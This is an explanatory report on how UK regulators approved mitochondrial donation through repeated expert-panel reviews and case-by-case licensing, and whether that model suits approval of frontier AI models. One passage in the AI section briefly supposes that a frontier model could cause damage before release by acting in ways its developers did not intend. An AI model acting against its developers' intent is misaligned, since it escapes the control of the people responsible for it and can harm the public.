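# Staged expert review and case-by-case licensing: mitochondrial donation as a model for approving frontier AI

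## Mitochondrial donation and the question of approving AI models

Mitochondrial donation is a form of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in which the child gets its nuclear DNA, nearly all of the genome, from its mother and father, and its mitochondrial DNA from an egg donor. Doctors use it to help women who risk passing on serious mitochondrial disease. British law banned its use in treatment until 2015, when Parliament lifted the ban after three scientific reviews and a public consultation. Even then, a clinic needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the UK regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research, and a separate approval for each patient. According to the HFEA (2025), no other country had licensed the treatment before.

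Governments face a comparable decision about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models also offer real benefits, but nobody can yet rule out severe harm, and someone has to decide how much evidence to require before people use them.

### Mitochondria and inherited disease

Mitochondria are small structures that produce a cell's energy. Almost every human cell except the red blood cell contains them, and one cell may hold from a few hundred to several thousand. They carry their own DNA, separate from the chromosomes in the nucleus. *Relatively (im) material* (Jones and Holme, 2013) puts mitochondrial DNA at about 0.1% of a person's DNA, with 37 genes compared with roughly 25,000 in the nucleus.

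Mutations in this DNA can leave organs short of energy. The effects range from muscle weakness and poor sight or hearing to learning disabilities and heart, liver and kidney disease, according to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015). Children with the most severe forms are likely to die young, and there is no cure. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about one birth in 5,000 is affected. Mutations in nuclear DNA also cause some mitochondrial disease, which mitochondrial donation cannot prevent.

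A child's mitochondria come from the egg, so only mothers pass the mutations on. In some women every copy of the mitochondrial DNA is mutated, a condition called homoplasmy. All their children inherit only mutated copies, although not all of them fall ill. Other women have heteroplasmy, a mixture of normal and mutated copies, which doctors measure as the percentage that is mutated. Their children's prospects are much harder to predict because the mitochondrial DNA goes through a "bottleneck" while a woman's eggs are forming. The proportions shift at random, so one egg may carry very little mutated DNA and the next a great deal. As a result, a mother with mild symptoms or none can have a severely ill child.

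Embryo testing, or preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), uses this variation. The clinic creates several embryos by IVF, takes one cell from each on the third day, measures the share of mutated DNA and picks an embryo with a low share. At the Newcastle clinic that Hyslop and colleagues describe, staff prefer embryos below 30%. That threshold excluded 42% of the better-quality embryos, even among women the clinic had judged suitable for testing.

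Women whose eggs carry mostly mutated mitochondrial DNA may have no suitable embryo to select. A homoplasmic woman, whose mitochondrial DNA all carries the mutation, cannot produce an embryo with a low level of it, and a woman with very high heteroplasmy is unlikely to. The HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) put the share of at-risk patients with homoplasmic eggs at about 20%. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, describe three women who could use none of their tested embryos because all had too much mutated DNA.

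These women could already avoid passing on the disease by using a donated egg, an option the HFEA's reviewers called safe, but the child would have no genetic link to its mother. Mitochondrial donation was therefore meant only to give a small group of women a healthy child who was also genetically theirs. The Department of Health cited an estimate from researchers that the treatment might help 10 to 20 families a year at first and about 80 once it was well established.

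### The two techniques

Maternal spindle transfer (MST) takes place before fertilisation. In a mature egg the mother's chromosomes sit together on a structure shaped like a spindle.

1. An embryologist draws the spindle, with its chromosomes, out of the mother's egg. A little of the surrounding cell fluid comes with it.
2. The embryologist removes the donor's spindle from an egg with healthy mitochondria and discards it.
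3. The mother's spindle goes into the donor's egg, and the two fuse.
4. The father's sperm fertilises the rebuilt egg, which then develops as an ordinary IVF embryo would.

Pronuclear transfer (PNT) takes place just after fertilisation, when the chromosomes from the egg and sperm are still in two separate packets called pronuclei. Hyslop and colleagues describe how Newcastle uses this method.

1. The clinic freezes the patient's eggs and keeps them until fresh donor eggs are available.
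2. Staff inject sperm into both sets of eggs, normally from the same man.
3. Between 8 and 13 hours later, an embryologist takes the two pronuclei out of the patient's fertilised egg and removes the donor's pronuclei from hers.
4. The patient's pronuclei, after brief contact with an agent that makes membranes fuse, go under the outer shell of the donor's fertilised egg.
5. The embryo grows for five or six days, and the clinic places one embryo in the womb or freezes it for later.

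The exchange succeeded in 127 of the clinic's 160 attempts. PNT uses up a fertilised egg each time, while MST uses up an unfertilised one, which matters to people who object to destroying embryos.

Both methods always carry over some of the mother's mitochondria with her nuclear DNA. The main scientific worry is that this carryover could lead to reversion, a later rise in the mother's mitochondrial DNA that could bring the disease back. An error could also affect later generations, since a girl born after the treatment will pass her mitochondria on to any children she has.

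### The law before 2015

British fertility law goes back to the birth of the first IVF baby in 1978. Four years later the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. *HL Deb 31 October 1984 vol 456 cc524-31* (1984), the Hansard record of the House of Lords debate on the report, contains a minister's summary of its 60-odd recommendations. The committee wanted a statutory body to license and inspect fertility services and embryo research, an absolute limit of 14 days on the development of embryos in the laboratory, and some procedures made criminal. Its members did not expect moral agreement, but they thought that most people, whatever their beliefs, wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed".

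In the same debate Lord Winstanley, a doctor, warned that the technology was changing so fast that a new law might be out of date by the time it passed. He proposed setting up the licensing body quickly and taking longer over the bans.

Parliament adopted the main proposals six years later. Under section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo without a licence, and no licence can allow an embryo to be kept past 14 days. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which works at arm's length from ministers and gets its money from licence fees, charges on IVF treatment and a small government grant.

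One clause of the original Act barred any licence for replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, which nearly describes PNT. When researchers at Newcastle University applied to study PNT in the laboratory, the HFEA's licence committee turned them down. An appeal committee heard evidence on the science and on how to read the Act, and granted the licence in 2005, as CORDIS's *HFEA awards licence for pioneering mitochondrial research* reported. The licence covered research only.

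In 2008 Parliament amended the Act so that clinics may place only "permitted" eggs, sperm and embryos in a woman. The definition, under the heading *Activities governed by the Act*, excludes any with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. It rules out gene editing, cloning and mitochondrial donation. But the same section lets ministers make regulations that treat an egg or embryo as permitted after a "prescribed process designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". This power does not extend to other diseases or to sperm. The regulations also needed a vote in each House, as Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015) explains.

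Parliament accepted an exception in principle while the technique was still experimental, and kept the decision on timing for itself. The safety standard was less settled. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) envisaged the technique's use once it was available and "proven safe". By 2015 the Department of Health was asking Parliament to consider whether it was "safe enough", a lower standard and probably the only one a new treatment could meet.

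The 1990 Act is still in force, but parts of it are out of date. In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in medicine and biology, noted that the existing rules don't cover the embryo-like structures scientists now grow from stem cells. The Council wants Parliament to amend the Act.

*The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) lifted the ban for MST and PNT. Everett (2017), in *HFEA grants first UK licence to carry out mitochondrial donation*, reported the first clinic licence, which came about a year and a half after the regulations took effect. The process took twenty years from research licence to published births.

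| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Newcastle University obtains a research licence for PNT, on appeal | HFEA; CORDIS |
| November 2008 | Amended Act gives ministers the power to lift the ban by regulations | *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* |
| 2010 | Newcastle researchers ask the government to use the power | Department of Health |
| April 2011 | Expert panel delivers its first review | HFEA |
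| 2012 | HFEA runs a public dialogue and consultation | HFEA |
| March 2013 | Government receives the second review and the consultation findings | HFEA |
| February–May 2014 | Government consults on draft regulations | Department of Health |
| June 2014 | Panel delivers its third review | Department of Health |
| 3 and 24 February 2015 | Commons, then Lords, approve the regulations | Law & Religion UK |
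| 29 October 2015 | Regulations come into force | *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* |
| December 2016 | After a fourth review, the HFEA approves clinical use | Everett |
| 2017 | Newcastle Fertility Centre receives the first clinic licence | Everett |
| July 2025 | Newcastle team reports eight births | Hyslop and colleagues |

### Frontier models, deployment and approval

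The legal scholar Emma Cave credits the Warnock committee with a regulatory model relevant to "other ethically charged scientific developments". Whether advanced AI is one of them depends on what a regulator would be approving.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the best models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models with software that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on enormous amounts of text and other data. Engineers don't program each ability separately, so developers test a model to find out how well it can do a task. A model that can repair a computer program may also be able to find the flaw that lets an intruder into it. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

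Deployment means putting a model to use, and it can begin well before the public hears of the model. A company may first use the model for its own research and programming, then offer it to selected customers, and only later make it available to everyone. Throughout, the model can stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can restrict or withdraw it. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies.

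Under approval regulation, nobody may use a product until a public authority has judged evidence about it and given permission. New medicines are a familiar example. The applicant has to produce the evidence, and if it is too weak, the product stays off the market. Other rules are weaker or take effect later. A company may have to publish a safety report or notify an official, or a court may award damages after someone has been hurt. Developers of frontier models still mostly decide for themselves whether to release them.

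The law on mitochondrial donation had an obvious point at which to require permission for treatment, when a clinic places an egg or embryo in a woman. Before that, researchers could work on the technique for years under research licences without putting any child at risk. AI has no equally clear point, because a model capable of serious damage can do some of it before release, if someone steals it or if it acts in ways its developers did not intend. A law that applied only at public release would miss those cases.

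The capabilities that matter here are those that could cause severe harm, such as giving an amateur expert help with a biological weapon or disabling a country's power grid. Each part of the British process has to be assessed separately for these capabilities, because the parts served different purposes and relied on different conditions. An expert panel that reviews the same technology repeatedly might suit AI well. Patient-by-patient approval looks much harder to copy, since the HFEA had approved 35 patients by July 2025 and a popular AI model has many millions of users. Consent also differs, because a woman who chose mitochondrial donation took a risk for herself and her future child after doctors had explained it to her, whereas the victims of a misused model may never have used it.

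## Four reviews by one expert panel, 2011 to 2016

The HFEA convened a panel of five or six biologists and doctors in 2011 to give scientific advice on mitochondrial donation, and called it back three times over the next five years. Two members served on every review: Peter Braude of King's College London and Robin Lovell-Badge, then of the Medical Research Council's National Institute for Medical Research. The panel could only advise. Ministers and Parliament decided whether to change the law, and the HFEA's board decided whether clinics could start. The panel's value as a model for AI depends on how it reached its conclusions and how independent it was.

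The HFEA's standing committee on new science discussed the techniques in May 2010. Its members thought MST and PNT promising but wanted more safety tests of PNT, including animal studies of development after an embryo implants in the womb. In February 2011 the health secretary asked for a broader review. According to the HFEA's *Call for evidence* (2011), he would use the review to decide whether to consult the public on regulations. The panel had until mid-April to report.

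| Review | Who asked for it | Call for evidence | Panel | Decision it informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Health secretary | February to 15 March | Six members, chaired by Neva Haites | Whether to consult the public |
| March 2013 | Health secretary | 4 to 18 January | Five members, chaired by Haites | Whether to draft regulations |
| June 2014 | Government | 7 to 21 March | Five members, chaired by Andy Greenfield | Whether to ask Parliament to lift the ban |
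| November 2016 | HFEA | 13 to 21 July | Six members, chaired by Greenfield | Whether clinics could apply for a licence |

### How the panel worked

Each review followed much the same steps. The HFEA invited experts and professional bodies to send published studies, unpublished results or written opinions, and panel members added papers they had found. The panel then questioned researchers who worked directly on the techniques. The HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid mitochondrial disease* (2014) lists seven participants in that year's workshop, three of them from Newcastle University. Two others, Edward Morrow of Sussex University and Iain Johnston of Imperial College London, had raised concerns about how a donor's mitochondria might interact with another woman's DNA.

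The panel's terms of reference covered only safety and efficacy, and it set aside ethical and legal questions unless they affected the research it was proposing. Opponents still wrote in. One of the 17 submissions in 2014 was a statement signed by the head of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, and 52 others. The panel listed these submissions among its evidence but chose its workshop guests for their work on the methods.

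This narrow remit excluded an argument that some opponents thought decisive. Human Genetics Alert, a British campaign group, argued in its criticism of the 2011 report that egg donation already offered a safe way to avoid the disease, so the HFEA should be cautious about anything riskier. Laboratory data cannot settle whether a genetic link between mother and child is worth extra risk. The group also objected on scientific grounds that such invasive handling could disturb epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. The panel addressed this objection in 2013 and found no evidence of a significant effect on health, though it could not rule out some alteration of the marks.

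### The list of critical experiments

In its first report the panel said that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe, but that there was too little of it to be confident. It therefore named a minimum set of experiments that researchers had to complete before anyone could consider MST or PNT safe for patients. The HFEA's *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid mitochondrial disease* (2013) restates them:

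1. MST using human eggs that researchers then fertilise with sperm.
2. PNT using normally fertilised human eggs, with ordinary embryos made by sperm injection as a comparison.
3. PNT in a non-human primate, with proof that the offspring are normal.

A second list held eight studies that the panel thought useful but not essential, such as checks on the embryos' chromosomes and gene activity.

The lists gave laboratories specific experiments to work on. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the report on mitochondrial disease commissioned by the HFEA*, Doug Turnbull of Newcastle University said his team had already begun some of them. The team's progress depended mainly on how many women donated eggs.

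By March 2013 a team in Oregon led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov had completed the first experiment. The team carried out MST on 65 donated eggs and kept another 33 as controls. About half of the treated eggs fertilised abnormally, but the others grew into blastocysts (embryos five or six days old) at a rate similar to the controls. A group in New York had also tried MST, but its researchers triggered the eggs to divide without sperm, so the results were weaker evidence about treatment. The panel accepted the Oregon result and asked for confirmation and better efficiency. Newcastle's PNT experiments were under way, and the panel wanted full details, preferably published, before it judged them.

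The panel also changed the list. It no longer required the primate experiment, which it now considered difficult and unnecessary, and it added a study of the mother's carried-over mitochondrial DNA. The study would test whether this DNA spread unevenly among the cells of an early embryo or increased in stem cells grown from such an embryo.

| Experiment | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
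| MST in human eggs, then fertilised | Critical | Done; confirmation wanted | Done; confirmation wanted | Further Oregon study published |
| PNT in normally fertilised human eggs | Critical | Under way | Under way | Newcastle study published |
| PNT in a non-human primate | Critical | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Behaviour of carried-over DNA in embryos and stem cells | Stem cell work desirable | Critical | Critical | Three stem cell studies published; a new risk found |

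### "Not unsafe": the 2014 review

By early 2014 the government had published draft regulations and wanted an updated scientific view before deciding whether to take them to Parliament. The panel concluded, as it had in 2011 and 2013, that the evidence "does not suggest that these techniques are unsafe". It added that researchers still had to finish some experiments before clinics offered treatment. MRC Harwell, Greenfield's own institute, announced the finding under the headline *Mitochondrial donation 'not unsafe'*.

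The Christian Medical Fellowship (CMF) questioned whether the panel's double negative amounted to calling the techniques safe enough. The Center for Genetics and Society's *"3-Person IVF" Update Reveals How Little We Know* called the same sentence the panel's strongest endorsement. The critics had a point, because a lack of evidence of harm means little when researchers have done few experiments. But the phrase accurately described what the panel knew, and the report set out the missing work beside it. Supporters were more confident, and one statement collected by the Science Media Centre (2014) welcomed the finding that there was "no evidence to suggest either technique is unsafe" and urged Parliament to pass the regulations swiftly.

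The panel could give a provisional answer because clinics would still need the HFEA's permission even if the law changed. The HFEA's 2014 report contrasts this with the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering whether to allow a clinical trial. If the FDA approved the trial, it would go ahead.

In October 2014 the panel issued an addendum on polar body transfer. A polar body is a tiny cell, shed by an egg, that contains a spare set of chromosomes and very few mitochondria. Moving those chromosomes into a donor's egg should therefore carry over less of the mother's mitochondrial DNA than MST or PNT does. The panel thought the method showed great promise, but the regulations did not include it.

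### From a decision on the law to a decision on treatment

After Parliament lifted the ban, the HFEA advised clinics not to apply until the panel had reported again. The HFEA commissioned this fourth review itself to help its board decide whether the techniques were ready for patients. The panel now had to judge whether the techniques were "sufficiently safe", a harder question than whether anything suggested they were unsafe. It also had to check whether researchers had met its 2014 recommendations.

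They largely had. Newcastle's study showed that PNT embryos from normally fertilised eggs could reach the blastocyst stage, with no detectable increase in chromosome abnormalities. The Oregon team repeated MST and included eggs from four women who carried disease-causing mutations. These eggs yielded six blastocysts, four of them good enough to transfer to a womb. The panel had stopped asking for experiments with such eggs. In 2013 it doubted that researchers could get enough of them, and in 2014 it decided that the scientific case did not outweigh the ethical concerns. The Oregon results suggest that the panel had been too pessimistic about whether such experiments were feasible.

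In the stem cell experiments, three groups found reversion in a minority of their cell lines, and nobody knew whether it would happen in a developing baby. According to the HFEA's 2016 report, the panel considered advising clinics to wait until scientists understood the cause. It rejected that as "too cautious", because families had a real need and prenatal tests could help manage a risk that might be small. It recommended cautious use of mitochondrial donation for women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help.

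That recommendation went beyond the science. The experiments showed that reversion could occur, but not how much of that risk was acceptable for the sake of a genetically related child. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to fourth scientific review*, David Clancy of Lancaster University complained that the panel had not clearly defined "safe" and that he could not tell what result would have led it to advise against treatment. The panel had compared the techniques with embryo testing, where doctors already accept some mutated DNA, but it had not stated how many affected children would be unacceptable.

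Clancy pointed to a report by US experts that recommended transferring only male embryos at first, to avoid changes that later generations would inherit. The panel objected that choosing embryos by sex would require more handling, leave fewer to transfer and exclude normal female embryos. Clancy replied that the extra handling was minor compared with mitochondrial donation itself.

### Did the panel lower the bar on primates?

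The panel gave several reasons in 2013 for dropping the primate experiment. Unpublished results indicated that fertilised macaque eggs survived PNT badly. Published studies had also found differences between macaque and human eggs, such as in how well they withstood freezing. The panel concluded that the macaque might be a poor model for this purpose and that results from it could be misleading. It also considered the use of primates for uninformative experiments an ethical concern.

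On a favourable reading, the panel had learned that macaques might be a poor guide to PNT in humans, because PNT takes place in the first hours of development, when the two species appeared to differ. Macaque tests could also make a technique look safer than it was. Macaque eggs were less prone than human eggs to abnormal fertilisation after MST, so a success in monkeys might have been falsely reassuring. The panel published its reasons. At the same review it added the experiment on carried-over DNA that later revealed reversion, so it was not simply clearing the way for approval.

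On a less favourable reading, the panel abandoned a test after the technique had failed it, but went on citing macaques when the results were encouraging. In its 2013 report, the panel took reassurance from four healthy male macaques born after MST, which the Oregon team had followed for three years. Speaking of Research's *UK regulator gives cautious thumbs up to advanced IVF techniques to prevent mitochondrial disease* (2013) contrasted those monkeys with the lack of similar evidence on offspring born after PNT. Experiments on human embryos and stem cells could not supply that evidence, because they cannot show whether a baby will be healthy.

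The differences between the species make the first reading a more convincing explanation of why the panel changed its mind. Even so, the change meant that less evidence would be available before the first patients were treated. In 2016 the panel had a report of one apparently healthy baby born after MST. For PNT, which was further advanced in Britain, it discussed a single human pregnancy, in a woman treated for infertility. Doctors had reduced triplets to twins, and both twins died before birth, probably because of complications of the multiple pregnancy. The panel acknowledged that some risk would remain until someone tried the techniques in people. It did not mention that the primate study was the only experiment on its original list meant to show that PNT produced healthy offspring.

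### How independent was the panel?

The HFEA said it chose the panel's members for their broad expertise and because they had no direct interest in the outcome. It also called the panel independent in the title of its announcement, *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment*. On the same page, it identifies Greenfield as both panel chair and HFEA board member.

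*Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016* (Barton, 2016) lists the expert panel's leader among the members present when the board considered the panel's recommendations. Afterwards Medical Xpress (2016) quoted him, as an HFEA member, saying the board had acted because the "evidence suggests we should move forward". The board was therefore judging advice from a group that one of its own members had led.

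The HFEA was open about Greenfield's two roles and invited journalists to the meeting, and Greenfield was one of about ten board members. But the board was supposed to provide a separate check on the panel's advice. Papers for the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2016) set aside 95 minutes for the item, and six of the ten members at the previous month's meeting were lay people. They had little chance of challenging a colleague on technical evidence that the panel had studied for months. A panel chair from outside the board would have made the check more credible.

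Long service created a different problem. The panel argued that repeated reviews let it judge the direction of research as well as its current state, while Clancy suspected that it was determined to stick to its "direction of travel". Both can be true, since members who know a field's history can spot real progress but have also committed themselves to earlier conclusions. When the panel wrote that some risk would remain until someone tried the techniques, it cited a 2010 article that Braude had co-written. By 2016 Lovell-Badge had moved to the Francis Crick Institute, where one of the Newcastle PNT study's authors also worked. These links show how small the pool of experts was, though neither amounts to a direct interest.

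The final call for evidence was also short, running from 13 to 21 July 2016, about half the time allowed in 2013 and 2014. The panel held its first interviews on 18 and 19 July, so it had chosen those witnesses before the deadline for written evidence. Specialists were unlikely to miss the call, because the HFEA sent it directly to more than 60 experts and professional bodies, most of which had received the original one. The panel also contacted researchers later and held more interviews in October. People outside this group had little time to prepare a detailed criticism. Since the report did not come out until the end of November, extending the call by two or three weeks would probably have caused few problems.

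Unpublished data helped the panel keep up with a fast-moving field, but it made outside scrutiny harder. The HFEA's 2016 report lists eleven written submissions and marks five as confidential, including manuscripts from Newcastle and Oregon. Another confidential submission was a reply from researchers at Newcastle and the Crick to a public paper by Morrow and a colleague, Fiona Ingleby, on gene activity in PNT embryos. Outsiders could not judge whether the reply answered the paper. The main Newcastle and Oregon studies had at least appeared in *Nature* by the time the board met.

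## How the evidence thresholds were set

The expert panel had no stated limit on harm, so it defined "sufficiently safe" indirectly. It compared mitochondrial donation with embryo testing, which doctors already offered, and examined how much of the mother's mitochondrial DNA reached the embryo and what happened to it there. It then narrowed the group of women who could have the treatment and endorsed minimum standards for the embryologists.

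### Embryo testing as the yardstick

Embryo testing lowers a child's share of mutated mitochondrial DNA but often does not remove it. The HFEA's 2016 review lists 11 births after embryo testing for mitochondrial disease. In four cases the clinic had transferred at least one embryo with more than 5% mutated DNA. One woman received two embryos with 53% and 59% mutated DNA, and her baby had 63%. Another child came from an embryo with 48% mutated DNA, carrying a mutation that seldom causes symptoms below 60%.

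The target for MST and PNT was under 5%. Doctors already accepted much higher levels when they selected embryos by testing, and the panel counted this gap in favour of the new techniques.

The comparison showed which levels clinics would tolerate, not which levels are safe. The review does not describe the health of the child born with 63%. Clinics disagreed widely about safe levels, and some considered the parents' wishes when no embryo fell below the clinic's usual limit. The panel wanted clearer rules, set separately for each mutation. High levels were also the exception, since seven of the 11 births came from embryos at 5% or less.

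Embryo testing was also not a real option for the women the panel had in mind. They could use a donated egg, which looks less risky than mitochondrial donation, or conceive naturally, which looks much riskier. By comparing mitochondrial donation with embryo testing, the panel chose a standard somewhere between those two options.

### Where the 5% target came from

The 5% figure came from a mathematical model of how mitochondrial DNA is inherited, which Samuels and colleagues published in 2013. According to the HFEA's 2014 review, they considered a disease that appears when about 60% of a person's mitochondrial DNA is mutated, a fairly typical level. The disease was far less likely to return in the child or in later generations if MST or PNT brought the mutated share below 5%, but there was a significant chance of its return if the share stayed above that level.

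A low starting level limits how many children can end up with a high one. Suppose the share of mutated DNA drifts up or down purely by chance. Children will end up with different levels, but the average across a large group will stay where it began. If the average is 5%, no more than one child in 12 can reach 60%, because one child at 60% and eleven at zero already average 5%. The limit is one in 30 from a starting level of 2%, and one in two from 30%, the level below which Newcastle prefers to select embryos after testing. The actual risks would normally be lower than these upper limits.

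The arithmetic no longer holds if the mother's mitochondrial DNA multiplies faster than the donor's, because the average then rises. In 2014 the panel noted that the published model left out this possibility, but saw little evidence that it happened. The panel also knew of one mutation that had reportedly caused disease at a level below 10%, so a 5% target would leave little margin for it. Within two years, laboratory work gave the panel reason to take faster multiplication seriously.

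### Three laboratory studies

The first of the studies, *Towards clinical application of pronuclear transfer to prevent mitochondrial DNA disease* (Hyslop, Blakeley and colleagues, 2016), tested PNT at Newcastle on normally fertilised eggs. The team's most important change was to move the pronuclei about eight hours after injecting the sperm, rather than shortly before the first cell division as in earlier attempts. Survival of the rebuilt eggs rose from 59% to 92%.

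After further refinements, carryover was below 2% in 79% of the blastocysts, and no blastocyst had more than 5%. However, a figure for a whole embryo can hide variation between cells, and a few single cells contained as much as 12%.

The team also found no significant difference in gene activity between these embryos and ordinary ones. Morrow and Ingleby objected that the conclusions were premature without enough data for proper statistical modelling. The panel answered that such an analysis would probably need large numbers of human embryos, which was neither feasible nor ethically straightforward. That was a good reason not to demand the larger study, but without it the panel was less able to rule out small effects.

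In Oregon, Kang, Mitalipov and colleagues used MST on eggs from healthy donors and from four carriers of disease. About 75% of the fertilised eggs became blastocysts, similar to the rate for untreated eggs. Carryover was below 1% in all 22 embryos tested at the earliest stages.

Yamada and colleagues in New York did not fertilize the eggs after MST, as was also the case in their group's earlier work, so the panel ignored the study's success rates. The panel did accept the measurements of mitochondrial DNA, in which carryover averaged 0.2% and reached at most 2.2%.

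| | Newcastle | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | PNT | MST | MST |
| Fertilised with sperm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carryover in embryos | Under 2% in 79% of blastocysts; none above 5% | Under 1% | Average 0.2%; highest 2.2% |
| Stem cell lines | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Lines with reversion | 1 | 3 | 1 |

### Reversion in stem cells

Low carryover is reassuring only if it stays low. Mitochondrial DNA does not multiply during an embryo's first cell divisions, so measurements at that stage cannot show which kind will later predominate. All three teams therefore took cells from blastocysts and grew them as embryonic stem cell lines, in which mitochondrial DNA does multiply. They periodically moved some of the cells to a fresh dish, a step called a passage.

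In most lines the mother's mitochondrial DNA stayed scarce or vanished, but in five of the 31 (16%) it increased sharply. The three Oregon lines ended up with only the mother's mitochondrial DNA. In the New York line it rose from 1.3% to 53.2% by the 36th passage, then fell back to 1% by the 59th. Some colonies grown from that line kept only the mother's type and others only the donor's.

The 16% is a rough figure. The Newcastle team did not follow one of its five lines beyond the second passage, so only 30 lines were properly tested. *Mitochondrial replacement by genome transfer in human oocytes*, a 2020 review, describes four earlier lines from the New York researchers, all of which lost the mother's DNA completely. Even if the 31 lines were a fair sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 34%.

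Nobody could explain the pattern of reversion. The Newcastle line that reverted had begun with the most carryover, 4%, which suggested that larger amounts were dangerous. But in the other two studies, reversion was not obviously related to the starting level. The Oregon team found a small difference in two of its lines at a site where the copying of mitochondrial DNA begins. In a test-tube experiment, the donor's version made only a quarter as much of the material needed to start copying, but other lines reverted without that difference.

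The teams also disagreed about whether cells with more of the mother's mitochondrial DNA grew faster. The Oregon researchers found that they did. The New York researchers mixed cells containing two different types of mitochondrial DNA and saw no change in the proportions over six weeks, so they suspected that one type was copying itself faster inside each cell.

Scientists have still not settled the matter. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*, a review from June 2026, lists reversion as a risk even when carryover is low. In 2025, Hyslop and colleagues could not explain why two of the eight Newcastle babies had more of their mothers' mutated DNA than the others.

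### From a cell line to a child

The panel had asked for the stem cell experiments, but it doubted that they could predict what would happen in a pregnancy. Embryonic stem cells come from a group of cells that exists for only a few hours in an embryo. They contain few copies of mitochondrial DNA, so chance can change the proportions quickly. They also grow without the signals and neighbouring tissues of a developing body. Mitalipov told the panel that he had not seen reversion in stem cells from mice or macaques, which suggested that human stem cells might be unusual.

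Other findings made it harder to dismiss the problem as a laboratory quirk. When the New York team turned some of its unstable lines into more specialised cells, including heart muscle cells, the proportions of mitochondrial DNA kept changing. The test was imperfect because those lines had already reverted. There was also a worrying case from embryo testing, which involves no donor DNA. An embryo measured at 12% mutant mitochondrial DNA became a baby with 15% in cheek cells at birth and 52% in urine cells six weeks later.

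There was very little direct evidence from pregnancies. The two PNT fetuses and the baby born after MST showed no obvious reversion, but even if reversion occurred in 16% of pregnancies, the chance of seeing none in three would be about 59%.

Five macaques born after MST had shown no reversion in skin, blood or urine. But in an earlier experiment, the Oregon researchers had found about 15% carried-over DNA in two of 24 eggs from two macaque fetuses, although the fetuses' other tissues had little or none. A healthy girl might therefore have some eggs with much higher levels of carried-over DNA than the rest of her body. The panel suggested that women born after mitochondrial donation could have their own eggs or embryos tested.

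### Going ahead without an explanation

The panel rejected waiting for an explanation as "too cautious", and it was right that delay had a real downside. HFEA staff told the board in December 2016 that suitable patients were already waiting, and the panel had pointed out two years earlier that such women become less fertile as they age.

The panel's appeal to prenatal tests was weaker. The panel acknowledged that a sample from the placenta, the amniotic fluid or the fetus's blood might not reflect levels elsewhere in the body. Some women would decline the tests, and no prenatal test can detect a rise after birth, such as the one in the embryo-testing case.

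Researchers showed in 2016 that they could grow human embryos in the laboratory to about 13 days, just inside the legal limit. The panel suggested using this method to look for reversion, but listed it as further research and did not make it a condition of treatment. Finding no reversion by day 13 would not have ruled it out later in pregnancy. But a rise in the mother's mitochondrial DNA by then would have shown that the problem was not confined to stem cells, so the panel could reasonably have asked for the experiment first.

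The panel managed the uncertainty by limiting treatment to women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. The HFEA's staff noted that this group was smaller than the regulations allowed. If the first children showed no significant reversion, the HFEA could open the treatment to others.

Comparing the risks of each option justifies the restriction. A woman with a good chance of having a healthy child through embryo testing would exchange a familiar treatment for an unknown risk of reversion. A homoplasmic woman can't rely on embryo testing, so even with a one-in-six chance of reversion, mitochondrial donation would improve the chances that a child genetically related to her would be healthy.

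Reversion would, however, be especially harmful to the children of the women the panel had chosen as having the most to gain from treatment. One of the Oregon lines that reverted came from a patient who also had some normal mitochondrial DNA, and her normal DNA took over. A child in that position would be healthy. A homoplasmic woman has no normal copies to pass on, so reversion could only bring back the mutation.

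### The mismatch objection

Some biologists had a different worry, that a donor's mitochondria might not work properly with another family's nuclear DNA. Mitochondria depend on proteins from both sets of genes, which have evolved together. Morrow argued that mitochondrial donation was more likely than ordinary reproduction to disrupt how these genes work together. In a child conceived naturally, the mitochondrial DNA has already worked with the mother's nuclear genes and only the father's are new to it, whereas after mitochondrial donation both parents' nuclear genes are new to it.

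Morrow's main evidence came from fruit flies, in which changing the mitochondrial DNA affected gene activity in males and sometimes damaged their fertility. Morrow suggested that similar problems might go unnoticed in people if affected embryos failed to implant or were miscarried early. The healthy macaques did not settle the question. One expert told the panel that a meaningful test would need about 40 offspring, with more than five combinations of DNA.

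Experiments on mice gave conflicting results:

- Sharpley and colleagues (2012) bred mice with a mixture of two normal types of mitochondrial DNA. *Mitochondrial Genetic Drift after Nuclear Transfer in Oocytes*, a 2020 review, reports that the mice were less active, reacted more strongly to stress and did worse on cognitive tests.
- Burgstaller and colleagues (2014) put mitochondrial DNA from four wild mouse populations into a laboratory strain. In some tissues one type gained on the other, and the effect was stronger when the two types were less closely related.
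- Latorre-Pellicer and colleagues (2016) replaced one strain's mitochondrial DNA with another's through repeated breeding. The altered mice aged better, and their median lifespan was 16% longer.
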